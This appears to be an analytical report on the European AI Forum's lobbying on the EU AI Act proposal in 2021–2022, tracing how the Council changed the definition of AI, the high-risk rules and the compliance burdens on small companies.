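# The European AI Forum's lobbying on the EU AI Act proposal, 2021–2022

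## What was the European AI Forum, and what did it tell the Commission?

The European AI Forum is a network of national associations that represent startups and small companies working on artificial intelligence in the European Union. On 6 August 2021, seven of its members sent the European Commission, the EU's executive, a joint comment on the AI Act, a law the Commission had proposed that April. The seven were KI Bundesverband (the German AI Association), Hub France IA, AI Austria, AI Cluster Bulgaria, Fundacja Digital Poland, AI4SI from Slovenia and CroAI from Croatia. They wrote at the top of the comment, *Feedback to the European Commission's regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021; "the August 2021 response"), that the proposal lacked clear definitions, a harmonised European approach and "operationalization", meaning criteria that a company could apply in practice.

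The Commission's feedback period closed that same day with 304 submissions, according to the legal news site JD Supra. Many other organisations were writing to the Commission about the same articles, which matters when judging how much credit the Forum should get for any changes to them.

### From conference to association

The European AI Forum began as an event. By its own account, CroAI, Hub France IA and the German AI Association launched it in June 2020, on the last day of Croatia's presidency of the Council of the EU. The country holding the presidency chairs the Council's meetings for six months, and the founders planned a conference towards the end of each term.

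More associations joined in. When NL AI Coalitie, the Dutch member, announced the third conference for 30 June 2021, it thanked eight partner associations, for a total of nine including itself. It gave the same number for the fifth conference, which Hub France IA ran from Paris on 30 June 2022. Membership seems to have been loosely defined at this stage. AI Sweden was among the partners in June 2021, yet the European AI Forum (2025) welcomed it as its "newest member organisation" four years later. Neither AI Sweden nor NL AI Coalitie signed the August 2021 response.

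The conferences gave the associations regular contact with officials. The June 2021 agenda included the coming regulation and "AI sandboxes: from theory to reality", and the organisers thanked the Commission and the Council along with their partners. The sixth conference took place online from Brussels on 15 December 2022, and its first panel discussed where the AI Act stood in the European Parliament, as ActuIA's *Retrouvez le replay de la sixième édition du « European AI Forum »* reported. This shows that officials were willing to hear the Forum, but it is weak evidence that anyone changed a draft as a result.

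The network became a legal entity only in 2023. Sifted's *European AI startups have a new lobbying group in Brussels* (2023) dates the launch to 22 May of that year. The Forum's profile on the events platform b2match lists it as an AISBL, a Belgian international non-profit association. It is now backed by 13 national associations and clusters and claims to represent over 3,000 companies, researchers and innovators, according to the European AI Forum's *No surprise, no wake-up call* (2026).

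In 2021 and 2022, while governments were rewriting the AI Act, the Forum was not yet a registered association. It spoke when its members agreed on a joint text. Otherwise, each association spoke through its own people and under its own name. According to its *European Policy* page, the German AI Association has had a task force on AI regulation, with a steering committee and working groups on certification and liability, on ethics and bias, and on high-risk uses and prohibitions. A press release from that association is therefore good evidence of its own position but weaker evidence of what all nine members wanted. Similar caution applies to the AI Act Impact Survey, which the German organisation appliedAI published on 12 December 2022 with several Forum members as contributors.

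### What the Commission had proposed

In its *Explanatory Memorandum* of April 2021, the Commission sorted uses of AI into three levels of risk (unacceptable, high, and low or minimal) and added separate transparency duties for certain systems. Summaries of the proposal often treat those duties as a fourth level, which Pingen (2021) called "limited risk" in the law journal *eucrim*.

The top category covers practices that the Commission wanted to ban. These include systems that manipulate people subliminally, or exploit the vulnerabilities of groups such as children, in ways likely to cause harm. They also include social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, police use of "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places, such as matching faces from live cameras against a database.

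The next tier is high-risk AI systems, which companies may sell if the systems meet set requirements. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a machine or a medical device, that existing law already requires an outside body to check. It is also high-risk if it serves one of the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and education. The Commission could later extend that list within fixed areas.

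Below the high-risk tier, chatbot users must be told that they are dealing with a machine, and similar disclosure rules apply to emotion recognition and deepfakes. Spam filters, which Pingen gives as an example of minimal risk, carry no obligations under the proposal.

Most of the work falls on the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system and puts it on the market. Take a startup that sells software for ranking job applicants. Before the first sale it would have to do the following:

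- run a risk management system, and a quality management system with written procedures for design, testing, data handling and incident reports;
- train and test the software on data that are "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", in the words of Article 10(3);
- write technical documentation and build in automatic logging;
- supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and its known risks;
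- design the software so that a person can oversee it, override its output and stop it.

The next step is the conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the requirements. Providers carry it out themselves for nearly all Annex III uses, including recruitment. For biometric identification, an outside body must carry it out unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards (technical norms from the European standards organisations) or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Products follow the procedure in their own sector's law. Once the startup has passed its own check, it signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark, enters the system in an EU database and keeps monitoring it after the sale. If the system is substantially modified, it needs a new assessment.

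Large manufacturers already know much of this from product safety law, but a software company of fifteen people may never have written a quality manual.

### How the proposal moved through the Council

Once the Commission had proposed the AI Act, the Parliament and the Council both had to approve the same text under the ordinary legislative procedure. *Artificial intelligence act*, a European Parliament briefing, describes the two institutions as being on an "equal footing". Each first works out its own position. The Council, made up of ministers from the member states' governments, calls its position a general approach. The Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022) explains that negotiations between the two institutions (trilogues) can begin once the Parliament also has a position. By August 2021 the Commission therefore no longer controlled the wording, and the Forum's requests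 could change the law only if governments or members of the Parliament took them up.

The Parliament worked slowly on the proposal. In a statement of 9 February 2022, the German AI Association (2022), speaking for itself, complained that far too little had happened since April 2021 and that the Parliament had decided only a few weeks earlier which committees were responsible. Two committees shared the lead, one for the internal market and consumer protection, the other for civil liberties. Their rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, presented a draft report in April 2022, but the committees had still not voted on it by the end of that year.

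The Council moved faster. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), a note dated 25 November, records its steps. Officials from the member states began discussing the proposal in a working party on telecommunications between April and June 2021, under the Portuguese presidency. Slovenia held the presidency in the second half of the year and wrote the first compromise text, which covered only Articles 1 to 7 and Annexes I to III. Those parts contain the definition of AI, the prohibitions and the rules on what counts as high-risk, so governments began redrafting with the subjects that the Forum had put first.

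France redrafted the rest, Articles 8 to 85 and the remaining annexes, and presented the first complete compromise on 17 June 2022. The Czech presidency began with a debate on policy options on 5 July and used the outcome to draft a second compromise. A third followed in September. Delegations sent written comments, the presidency produced a fourth version, and the working party discussed it on 25 October and 8 November. On 18 November the member states' ambassadors agreed unanimously to pass the final text to ministers without changes, and on 6 December 2022 the ministers adopted it as the Council's general approach.

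National delegations negotiated in these meetings, so an association that wanted a sentence changed had to persuade a government or the presidency. The note does not attribute any amendment to an outside group.

The Parliament and the Council adopted the final Act in 2024. The Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a note dated 14 May, put the text forward for adoption, and the Council adopted it later that month.

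### The seven-point plan of December 2020

The Forum stated its wishes four months before the Commission proposed the AI Act. The associations set out seven points in the Forum's *Joint recommendations for AI regulation in the European Union* (2020). The first is a general appeal for Europe to develop AI as well as use it, and the second is a request for flexible rules in proportion to the risk they are meant to reduce.

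The next three are more concrete. Where a sector such as healthcare, aviation or the car industry already has its own rules, lawmakers should apply those and update them if necessary. They should classify anything existing law does not cover according to its use, under a clear framework, and "only AI systems that bear high risk should be regulated." Since an AI system is rarely right every time, the associations wanted regulators to use the accuracy of human performance as the benchmark.

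The sixth point concerns sandboxes, which the associations pictured as test environments that each company sets up for itself under clear guidelines. The seventh is that small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) would need clear guidance, because following any new rule costs a large company relatively less. The EU defines SMEs as firms with fewer than 250 staff and a limited turnover or balance sheet.

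Some of this matches the April 2021 proposal well. The Commission placed nearly all the obligations on high-risk systems and folded the checks for AI in products into existing product law. But the Forum can hardly claim credit for the risk-based approach. Most respondents to the Commission's public consultation on its White Paper on AI had explicitly favoured such an approach, and that consultation ran from 19 February to 14 June 2020, closing about two weeks before the Forum's launch. The proposal differs on accuracy. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy in light of the system's purpose, without using human performance as a benchmark. The associations did not raise the human benchmark again in August 2021.

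### The August 2021 response, heading by heading

The response is a short paper under eight headings, after a few opening lines. In brief, the seven associations made these points:

1. Definition: almost any software could count as AI under the proposal, so the Commission should narrow the definition, while also covering other techniques that have an equivalent effect.
2. Risk-based approach: the approach is welcome, but the categories are unclear and SMEs need more detailed compliance standards.
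3. Guidelines: the Commission should provide guidance for particular applications and industries, and develop it jointly with AI developers.
4. Harmonised European framework: no member state should gain an advantage from lower sanctions or easier audits.
5. Data and bias: the data quality rule in Article 10(3) is unrealistic, data now locked in silos should become available under safeguards, and the law should separate unwanted societal bias from useful technical bias.
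6. Recitals: these introductory paragraphs, which explain the purpose of the articles, are too general and rest on assumptions about AI, so the Commission should rewrite them.
7. Sandboxes: startups should be able to create their own under a code of conduct, without compulsory supervision, and comply in full once they leave.
8. Prohibition of biometric surveillance: the ban should be wider and allow no exemptions based on the type of crime.

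The associations say little about money in the paper, which is odd for business groups. They give no estimate in euros of what compliance would cost, and they do not repeat the point about relative burdens from December 2020. They mention expense only in passing, in the discussion of sandboxes, where they accept that startups leaving the test phase should be "obliged to invest in fully complying" with the Act. They mostly complain that a small company cannot tell from the Act's text which category its product falls into or what it would have to do.

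The eighth heading is also surprising, because in it an industry group asked for a broader ban than the Commission had proposed. The associations objected to the "worrisome exceptions" to the ban on live identification by the police. They wanted the ban to cover identification from stored footage too, and to bind private actors working for public authorities. They argued that indiscriminate mass surveillance endangers democratic societies.

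That passage probably came from AI Austria, in Vienna, whose own feedback on the proposal used the same words and even the same misnumbered list of extensions, which runs (i), (i), (ii) in both papers. Four more of its passages, on techniques with equivalent effect, data silos, support for sandboxes and more detailed standards, recur almost verbatim in the joint response. AI Austria's paper is undated, so the borrowing could have gone the other way. But everything AI Austria asked for on these five subjects appears in the joint text, spread over five different headings among material that its own paper lacks, as you would expect if the joint statement was pieced together from members' drafts. If so, the call for a stricter ban started with one association, and the other six were willing to sign it.

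## Did the Council narrow the definition of AI, and was that the Forum's doing?

The Council narrowed the definition of AI, but by less than its summary of the change suggests. Larger lobby groups and many governments also wanted a narrower definition, and the Council did not adopt the one unusual part of the Forum's request.

### What the proposal counted as AI

Under Article 3(1) of the Commission proposal, software was an AI system if it met two conditions. It had to use at least one technique from Annex I, and it had to be able to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that influence its surroundings in pursuit of goals that people had set. Annex I listed these techniques:

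- machine learning, including deep learning;
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, which draw conclusions from rules and facts that specialists have written down;
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

The last item is why the European AI Forum could claim that almost any existing or future software might count as AI. Suppose a startup sells a tool that scores job applicants. Its developers use logistic regression, a statistical method that long predates today's AI industry, to estimate from records of past hires how much weight to give experience, qualifications and test results. For each new applicant, the tool combines the weighted factors into a probability of success in the job. A spreadsheet could do this, but the proposal would still have classed the tool as AI, and as high-risk because Annex III includes recruitment.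 In *European AI Act*, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance raised a similar worry about the statistical models that insurers already use.

The Forum was still exaggerating the definition's practical effect. Sales-forecasting or route-planning software might have counted as AI, but its maker would have had few or no duties unless the software was for a prohibited or high-risk use.

### A narrower definition and a wider net

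The European AI Forum wanted the definition to cover "only real AI applications", but it did not propose wording or name a technique to delete. In the same paragraph, it asked that the Act's prohibitions and obligations also apply to "measures having equivalent effect". The phrase comes from EU trade law, which uses it to stop governments from replacing an import quota with another rule that has the same effect. The associations feared that a company could avoid the Act's rules by using a technique outside the definition for a banned or high-risk purpose.

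These two complaints sit badly together. If the definition already covered almost all software, hardly anyone could escape it by choosing a different technique.

The two requests are easier to reconcile as requests for a new text, but then the first loses most of its value. A narrower definition might leave out logistic regression, which would free the startup with the scoring tool from the high-risk rules. The equivalent-effect clause would then bring the tool back under those rules, because it can reject the same applicants for the same bad reasons as a neural network. Together, the requests would help the startup only if regulators accepted that simple, predictable software carries less risk. The Forum's condition that the techniques have "the same risk implication" allows for that, but the associations did not explain how a company should measure it, even though their paper complains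 about unclear categories. The clause also appears in AI Austria's own feedback, so the associations may have combined two members' ideas without checking whether they were consistent.

A year later the German AI Association, speaking for itself, asked for something more specific. In *Statement by Daniel Abbou on the AI Act*, written for a 26 September hearing of the German parliament's digital affairs committee, its managing director, Abbou (2022), wrote that the EU should adopt the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's definition. He credited the idea to AI Sweden. He also placed the list of techniques in "Annex 3", which is actually the list of high-risk uses, and did not mention equivalent effect.

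The Council had already moved on from the text Abbou was arguing against. In July the Czech presidency had prepared a draft that kept the basic concepts of the OECD definition but limited it to machine learning and knowledge-based approaches, according to Agence Europe's *Czech Presidency of EU Council wants to review European Commission's powers*. The OECD definition probably would not have helped his members much either. The 2019 version names no techniques and covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, so it would include the scoring tool.

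### What the governments adopted

Article 3(1) of the Council of the EU's *General approach* (2022) defines an AI system as one that operates with "elements of autonomy" and uses machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, or both to infer how to achieve a set of objectives. Statistical approaches are no longer a separate category.

The governments also deleted Annex I and the Commission's power to extend its list through delegated acts, which let the Commission amend parts of a law unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Instead, Article 4 lets the Commission specify the technical elements of the two remaining approaches through implementing acts, which national officials vote on in committee. *The Challenge of Defining AI in the EU AI Act* (Boone, 2025) later argued that nobody should be able to change the definition outside the EU's legislative process, and the Council's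 changes went part of the way towards that.

New recitals 6a and 6b explain what the two approaches include, and they undo much of the narrowing. Recital 6a counts statistical techniques for learning and inference as machine learning and gives logistic regression as an example, so the scoring tool is still AI. The recitals also include Bayesian estimation and search and optimisation methods, which means most of the third group in Annex I moved there. The July draft, on which Germany commented in the Council of the EU's *DE comments on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), did not mention logistic regression. The drafters added it between July and November, which made the text worse for companies with simple statistical products.

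Some software falls outside the new definition. Recital 6 excludes systems that use rules defined solely by people to carry out operations automatically. If the startup replaced its regression with a rule awarding ten points for a degree and five for each year of experience, its tool would no longer count as AI. This is a real concession to makers of ordinary software, but the boundary is blurred because Recital 6b treats expert systems as AI even though human experts usually write the knowledge they contain. Recitals also only help courts interpret the articles and cannot create exemptions by themselves.

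The Council's text does not meet the equivalent-effect request. The hand-scored tool might reject the same applicants as the regression model, yet the startup would have no duties under the Act. The Forum had warned about this loophole, and nothing in Articles 3 to 5 closes it. Article 4 only lets the Commission spell out the two approaches already named, whereas the Commission's own proposal would have let it add other techniques with similar characteristics. Recital 8 says that remote biometric identification should be defined "irrespectively of the particular technology", but it applies only to AI systems, and the Commission had written that phrase before the Forum commented.

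One government, Slovenia, came close to the Forum's argument. In the *Slovenia non-paper on AI system definition* (Council of the EU, 10 October 2022), it objected that the Czech wording would miss some systems that can threaten safety and rights, such as AI planning and genetic algorithms, which improve candidate solutions by repeatedly varying and selecting them. It proposed adding "computational approaches" to Article 3 and keeping the Commission's power to update the list. But Slovenia did not want to regulate every system with an equivalent effect. It suggested exempting systems whose makers had hard-coded their behaviour in advance, which would have exempted the hand-scored tool. The Council kept the Czech structure.

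### The definition in the 2024 Act

The Council's wording was dropped in the negotiations with the Parliament. Agence Europe's *Presidency of EU Council sounds out Member States on key issues* reported that by July 2023 the Parliament had aligned its definition with the OECD's, while the Council had kept only parts of the OECD's text. The final Act follows the OECD definition closely. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with varying levels of autonomy, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments.

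The article names no techniques. Recital 12 mentions machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as ways to enable inference, and again excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. The regression tool is probably still AI because its developers derived the weights from data, but the hand-scored tool is not. Dropping the list partly serves the equivalent-effect idea, since a developer can no longer avoid the definition by choosing an unlisted method of inference, but software that infers nothing is still excluded, however much harm it does.

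The German AI Association was not satisfied, although it had now got roughly the definition it had asked for in September 2022. In a statement of 26 January 2024 under its German name, KI Bundesverband (2024) singled out the definition as a point it viewed critically, but did not explain why. It still warned against letting the Act fail, because months of uncertainty could do more damage, and asked for quick clarifications if the Act passed. CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, analysed responses to a Commission consultation and found that respondents also wanted clearer wording, with more precise meanings for "adaptiveness", "inference" and "autonomy". Industry organisations and companies that provide or use AI made up over 47% of those respondents, so this is mainly a business view.

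### Who else wanted a narrower definition

The Forum was one of many critics in the summer of 2021. On 4 August, two days before the joint response, the German digital industry association Bitkom (2021) called the definition "extremely broad" and asked the Commission to delete "statistical approaches" and "inference and deductive engines" from Annex I. DIGITALEUROPE (2021), which represents technology companies across Europe, objected on 10 August that the definition covered "basic" algorithms. It suggested limiting the definition to techniques that might pose a high risk, for instance because they evolve. In October the employers' confederation BusinessEurope, in *The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)* (2021), recommended the definition from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which had advised the Commission. That definition centres on intelligent behaviour and some degree of autonomy.

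Bitkom can claim slightly more credit for the result than the Forum, because it named a category that the Council then removed from the definition. But the recitals restored statistical techniques and kept inference and deductive engines, so Bitkom did not really get what it wanted either. BusinessEurope (2022) praised the Council's definition a week before ministers adopted it, especially for reflecting the idea of autonomy, which it linked to the OECD's work.

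Governments had been making similar complaints since autumn 2021. In the Council of the EU's *AT comments on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), circulated on 3 November, Austrian officials wrote that the Annex I techniques would turn "almost any modern software code" into an AI application. This is very similar to the Forum's sentence, and AI Austria had signed the joint response. It is the best textual evidence of the Forum's influence, but it is weak. The officials supported their point with a definition the Commission had used earlier, an argument missing from the joint response. Their comment on Article 3(1) also leaves out equivalent effect, the idea most likely to appear if they had been working from AI Austria's paper.

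In the Council of the EU's *BG comments on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Bulgaria, home to another signatory, suggested a text based on the expert group's definition. BusinessEurope wanted the same, but they may have agreed only because both had read the same expert report. Governments had until 26 October to comment, and BusinessEurope published its paper a day later. Germany, commenting in September 2022, suggested no changes to recitals 6 and 6a but proposed cutting expert systems, symbolic reasoning, and search and optimisation methods from the examples in recital 6b, partly to make it easier to read. The Council kept those examples.

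The U.S. Government also recommended a narrower definition in its *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022), which criticised the draft for still covering "hand-crafted rules-based systems".

The strongest explanation for the change is that governments wanted it themselves. In the Council of the EU's *Options paper for the policy orientation debate on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), the incoming Czech presidency wrote that a "large number" of member states still found the definition too broad and ambiguous. It offered four options, ranging from a return to the Commission's text to a definition that covered only machine learning. The general approach largely follows one of the options in between. It includes machine learning and knowledge-based approaches in the definition, drops Annex I, and leaves the details to implementing acts.

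### Access and timing

The Forum did have access to senior policymakers. AI4SI helped organise the fourth conference in Ljubljana on 16 December 2021, during Slovenia's Council presidency. ActuIA (2021) listed Mariya Gabriel, the European commissioner for innovation and research, among the speakers. *Slovenia Leads Europe in AI Researchers Per Capita* (Total Slovenia News, 2021) reports that Slovenia's minister for digital transformation, Mark Boris Andrijanič, addressed the conference and said the first compromise text was already prepared.

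He was right about the timing, as the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021) is dated 29 November, seventeen days before the conference. It already required an AI system to use "learning, reasoning or modelling", a change meant to exclude traditional software. The presidency based this draft on discussions in the Council and written comments from 18 governments. The three conference panels that ActuIA listed were about biometric recognition, Europe's weaknesses in AI, and cybersecurity, not the definition.

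The next conference took place in Paris on 30 June 2022, five days before governments debated the Czech options. Its participants could still have argued for one of the options, but the presidency had written the options paper by 17 June.

Forum members may have spoken to officials privately before any of these dates, and AI4SI was well placed to do so in Slovenia. But the Slovenian government traced its position on the definition to its comments on the Commission's White Paper, and the consultation on that paper closed before the Forum launched.

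*AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) compared public consultation responses and found that businesses worried less about AI's downsides and favoured laxer rules than other non-state actors, especially in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. These findings make the Forum's first request look typical of business and its second look unusual, but they cannot show whose request changed the text.

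Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) holds much larger companies responsible. It describes a "lobby blitz" by Big Tech, mainly over general-purpose AI, and notes that the institutions also narrowed the definition. The campaign group counted at least 565 meetings on the Act between members of the Parliament and business interests. An article about its findings on the news site PYMNTS adds that no data are available on lobby meetings with the Council, the institution at issue here. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, about a peer-reviewed study from 2026, reports that the researchers acknowledge they cannot establish what effect companies' attempts to capture regulation had.

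Records from individual countries are more promising. *The Anatomy of Engagement* (Noršić 2024), a master's thesis from Zagreb, examined how CroAI and a firm called EuroNavigator lobbied together on the Act. It combined interviews and EU register data with data on Croatian companies' meetings at their country's permanent representation in Brussels, whose diplomats negotiate in the Council. Such material can show who got meetings and whether they thought the effort was worthwhile. Showing that the Forum changed the definition would require more specific evidence, such as a government proposing an idea that only the Forum or its members had put forward. The equivalent-effect clause was the obvious idea to look for, but the Council did not adopt it.

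## Did the Council ease the high-risk rules and their cost for small companies?

The Council lowered the maximum fines for all small companies and exempted the smallest from the most expensive duty. A startup with ten or more employees would still have paid most of the cost of complying. The Council barely shortened the list of high-risk uses, although by late 2022 several of the European AI Forum's members were complaining that the list covered too much.

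### How the complaint changed

In August 2021 the seven associations asked for clearer risk categories, but not for fewer systems to count as high-risk.

The German AI Association went further in its own statements. In February 2022 it praised a report by the European Parliament's committee on AI, which, as the association read it, called for clear high-risk criteria and found mandatory conformity assessments too burdensome for European AI companies. In his statement that September, Abbou called the high-risk category too broad because it included applications with little risk. He also doubted that startups and SMEs could afford conformity assessments, arguing that only large companies could pay outside auditors and that a small company checking its own product might be unable to set up the quality management system the Act requires. His association had already questioned the cost in its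 own comments on the Commission proposal, but the joint response did not include the point.

Abbou's argument about auditors matters mainly for biometrics companies and makers of products such as medical devices, since most other providers would check their own systems. His doubts about quality management apply to many more providers. But he gave no cost figure and did not name any use that lawmakers should remove from Annex III.

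In December 2022, the AI Act Impact Survey asked lawmakers to narrow the criteria so that only 5–15% of AI systems would be high-risk, the share the Commission had assumed. It set this target without proposing legal text or naming any uses to remove.

### What a high-risk product costs

The Commission estimated in its April 2021 explanatory memorandum that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The study behind its impact assessment (Renda, Arroyo, Fanni et al., 2021) gives a much higher figure, €29,277 per system, for a company not already doing any of the required work. That includes €10,733 for accuracy and robustness, €7,764 for human oversight, and only €4,390 for documentation and record-keeping.

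The quality management system costs far more. *AI Act Impact Survey* (Liebl and Klein, 2022) quotes the official estimates for a company of 50 employees. If the company had no system, it would pay €193,000 to €330,050 to set one up and take one product through the conformity assessment. If it already had one, it would pay €159,000 to €202,000 to upgrade and maintain it and bring one product to market. Renda and colleagues put the yearly upkeep of a new system at €71,400.

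Suppose the startup that sells software for ranking job applicants has fifteen employees, one product and no quality management system. On these figures it would pay:

- once: €193,000 to €330,050 for the quality management system and the first assessment;
- every year: €71,400 for upkeep;
- for each product: up to €29,277 to meet the technical requirements, plus an assessment for every product after the first.

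If upkeep starts in the second year, the first three years cost roughly €365,000 to €502,000. A second product would add about €30,000 plus the cost of its assessment, so the cost per product is highest for companies with only one. This startup would probably spend less than the estimate, because it is smaller than the company the estimate assumes and presumably tests its software already. It would still have to write procedures on the same subjects as a company three times its size.

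Critics of the Act used the same numbers to make a more dramatic case. Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, claimed that a high-risk system could cost an SME up to €400,000 and that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. The first figure matches the top of the set-up range plus one year's upkeep. Laurer, Renda and Yeung (2021), who co-wrote the study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* that the large sums apply only to companies that sell high-risk systems and have no quality management system yet. This is a good answer to the €31 billion claim, but the startup in the example is that kind of company and would still face the large sums.

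### What the governments changed

Article 6(3) of the Council's general approach adds an exception for systems listed in Annex III. A listed system is not high-risk if its output is "purely accessory" to the relevant decision or action and is therefore unlikely to create a significant risk. A tool that sorts applications into folders by language might qualify. The ranking tool almost certainly would not, because recruiters may never read the applications at the bottom of its list.

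The exception addresses Abbou's complaint about low-risk applications, but the Czech presidency had already put a version of it into its July 2022 draft, two months before he spoke. The exception also created new uncertainty, because the Commission would have had a year after the Act's entry into force to specify when an output is purely accessory. Until then, a startup would have had to guess whether its system's output qualified.

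The Council removed three uses from Annex III: police detection of deepfakes, crime analytics, and checks on whether travel documents are genuine. It added critical digital infrastructure and life and health insurance. The deletions mostly helped public authorities and their suppliers. The additions covered commercial markets, so a startup in health insurance was worse off than under the Commission proposal. Recruitment and education stayed on the list.

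Article 7 would also have let the Commission remove uses from the high-risk list if they no longer posed a significant risk and the change did not reduce overall protection. Before adding a use, the Commission would have had to consider the size and likelihood of its benefits. Abbou had complained that the proposal contained no such weighing of risks and benefits. But this criterion would have guided the Commission in revising the list, and a startup could not have used it to argue that its own product was harmless.

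The changes to the duties themselves were more useful. Risk management would cover only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or development, or by providing technical information. SMEs could replace the prescribed technical documentation with equivalent documents, unless the authority found them inappropriate. For the startup in the example, however, using equivalent documents would save only part of the €4,390 that Renda and colleagues estimated for documentation and record-keeping.

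Article 55a went much further, but for fewer companies. It exempted from the quality management system requirement microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. This exemption would save a nine-person version of the startup around nine-tenths of its first-year cost, but would save the fifteen-person version nothing. The article also exempted all SMEs from the new requirements for general-purpose AI systems, which customers can adapt to many tasks. Neither exemption covered companies with partner or linked enterprises, often a larger company that owns at least a quarter of their shares.

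The lower fines would have helped every SME. For breaches of most of the high-risk rules, the Commission proposed fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. The Council limited this to 2% of turnover for SMEs. If the startup had a turnover of €1 million, its maximum fine would fall from €20 million to €20,000, far less than a quality management system costs. Authorities could still order the startup to take its product off the market, which would hurt it more than the fine.

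### What the startups expected

The AI Act Impact Survey was published six days after ministers adopted the general approach, so its publication cannot have influenced that text. Early results are unlikely to have influenced it either, because the startups answered the survey between mid-October and mid-November, just before the ambassadors settled the wording.

Liebl and Klein collected answers from 113 startups and other AI developers in Austria, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden, and from 15 venture capital firms. National AI associations and initiatives, most of them Forum members, helped distribute the questionnaire, according to the slide version, appliedAI's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022). The companies were not a random sample, because those worried about the Act had more reason to reply. Of the companies that replied, 65% had looked into the Act before the survey.

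The most quoted result is that 33–50% of the systems would be high-risk, compared with the Commission's 5–15%. Each company classified its own flagship product after reading a short explanation, and Liebl and Klein acknowledge that they do not know how well the respondents understood the law. The questionnaire referred respondents to Annexes II and III but did not explain the exception for purely accessory outputs, and this omission may have inflated the figure. The comparison is uneven because the Commission's estimate covered all AI applications, including many routine tools that startups would not consider flagship products.

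The survey gives inconsistent figures for this result. One heading gives 33%, while the questionnaire for investors says that about 38% of startups expected to be high-risk and another 17% thought it possible. Investors read those numbers before answering questions about how the Act would change their plans, which may have made them more pessimistic. Most investors expected European AI startups to become less competitive, but the group was very small, and only 60% had looked into the Act beforehand, on what the survey calls a superficial level.

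A later study by appliedAI suggests that uncertainty was a large part of the problem. *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) classes 18% of 106 AI systems used in companies as high-risk, 42% as low-risk and 40% as unclear. The high-risk share is only slightly above the Commission's range, but it could reach 58% if all the unclear systems turned out to be high-risk. This supports the Forum's original request for clearer categories at least as well as its later demand for narrower ones.

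Sixty-three companies gave an answer on costs. About half of the answers fell between €160,000 and €330,000, and nearly 20% were higher. That range runs from the official estimate's cheapest case with an existing quality management system to its most expensive case without one. The answers are weak confirmation of the estimate, because the companies had just read it in the questionnaire and many may simply have repeated it. A four-person French startup answered that it could not estimate the cost.

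The summary also says that 16% of startups were considering giving up AI or leaving the EU, but the body of the report says around 12%. One figure may be a share of companies and the other a share of answers, because the 113 companies could choose several answers and gave 142 in total. The 16% could also be a mistake, because that is the share that expected the Act to have a positive effect on their business. Around half expected it to slow their development work.

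Respondents rated data governance and risk management as the hardest duties, while record-keeping, human oversight and technical documentation seemed manageable. The Council simplified technical documentation for SMEs, which eased one of the duties that worried startups least.

One startup, which was developing software to predict dangerous brain pressure in intensive care patients, said it expected to pay €300,000 to €400,000 for certification under the EU's medical device rules and wait about a year for an assessor. The founder could not estimate what the AI Act would add to this, but was seriously considering giving up high-risk AI and concentrating on the company's software for music and other creative work.

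### Does relief help a company that wants to grow?

Liebl and Klein dismissed exceptions for SMEs because startups want to grow and would have to redo their compliance work once they passed the size limit. The strength of this argument depends on where the limit is set.

The Council's simpler documentation and lower fines would apply until a company outgrew SME status, at 250 employees. The fifteen-person startup could double in size four times and still qualify. Under the EU's definition, it would lose the status only after exceeding the limits for two years in a row. By then it could probably afford a compliance department. Most startups never grow that large, so the relief would be useful even though it ends at 250 employees.

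The objection is much stronger for the exemption from quality management. A startup that raises money and hires quickly can pass ten employees within a year or two, just as it begins to sell its product. It would then have to document development work it had never recorded properly. A sensible founder would keep good records from the start, which reduces the saving. Still, it helps to postpone a bill of €200,000 or more until the company has revenue. Large customers may also insist on full documentation even if the law doesn't require it.

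### The 2024 Act and the Digital Omnibus

The final Act kept an exception for minor uses but dropped the words "purely accessory". Article 6(3), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), can exempt an Annex III system from the high-risk rules if, for example, it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for a human assessment. The exception never applies to systems that profile people, so the ranking tool remains high-risk.

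Small companies kept some of the Council's concessions in the final Act. SMEs can use a simplified documentation form, and their fines are capped at a fixed amount or a percentage of turnover, whichever is lower. For most breaches of the high-risk rules the percentage is 3%, which is €30,000 for a startup with a turnover of €1 million. But microenterprises lost their full exemption from the quality management duty and can simplify only parts of it.

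The EU changed the rules again before the high-risk requirements took effect. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, mainly delays and simplifies the Act. Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) moves the start of the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

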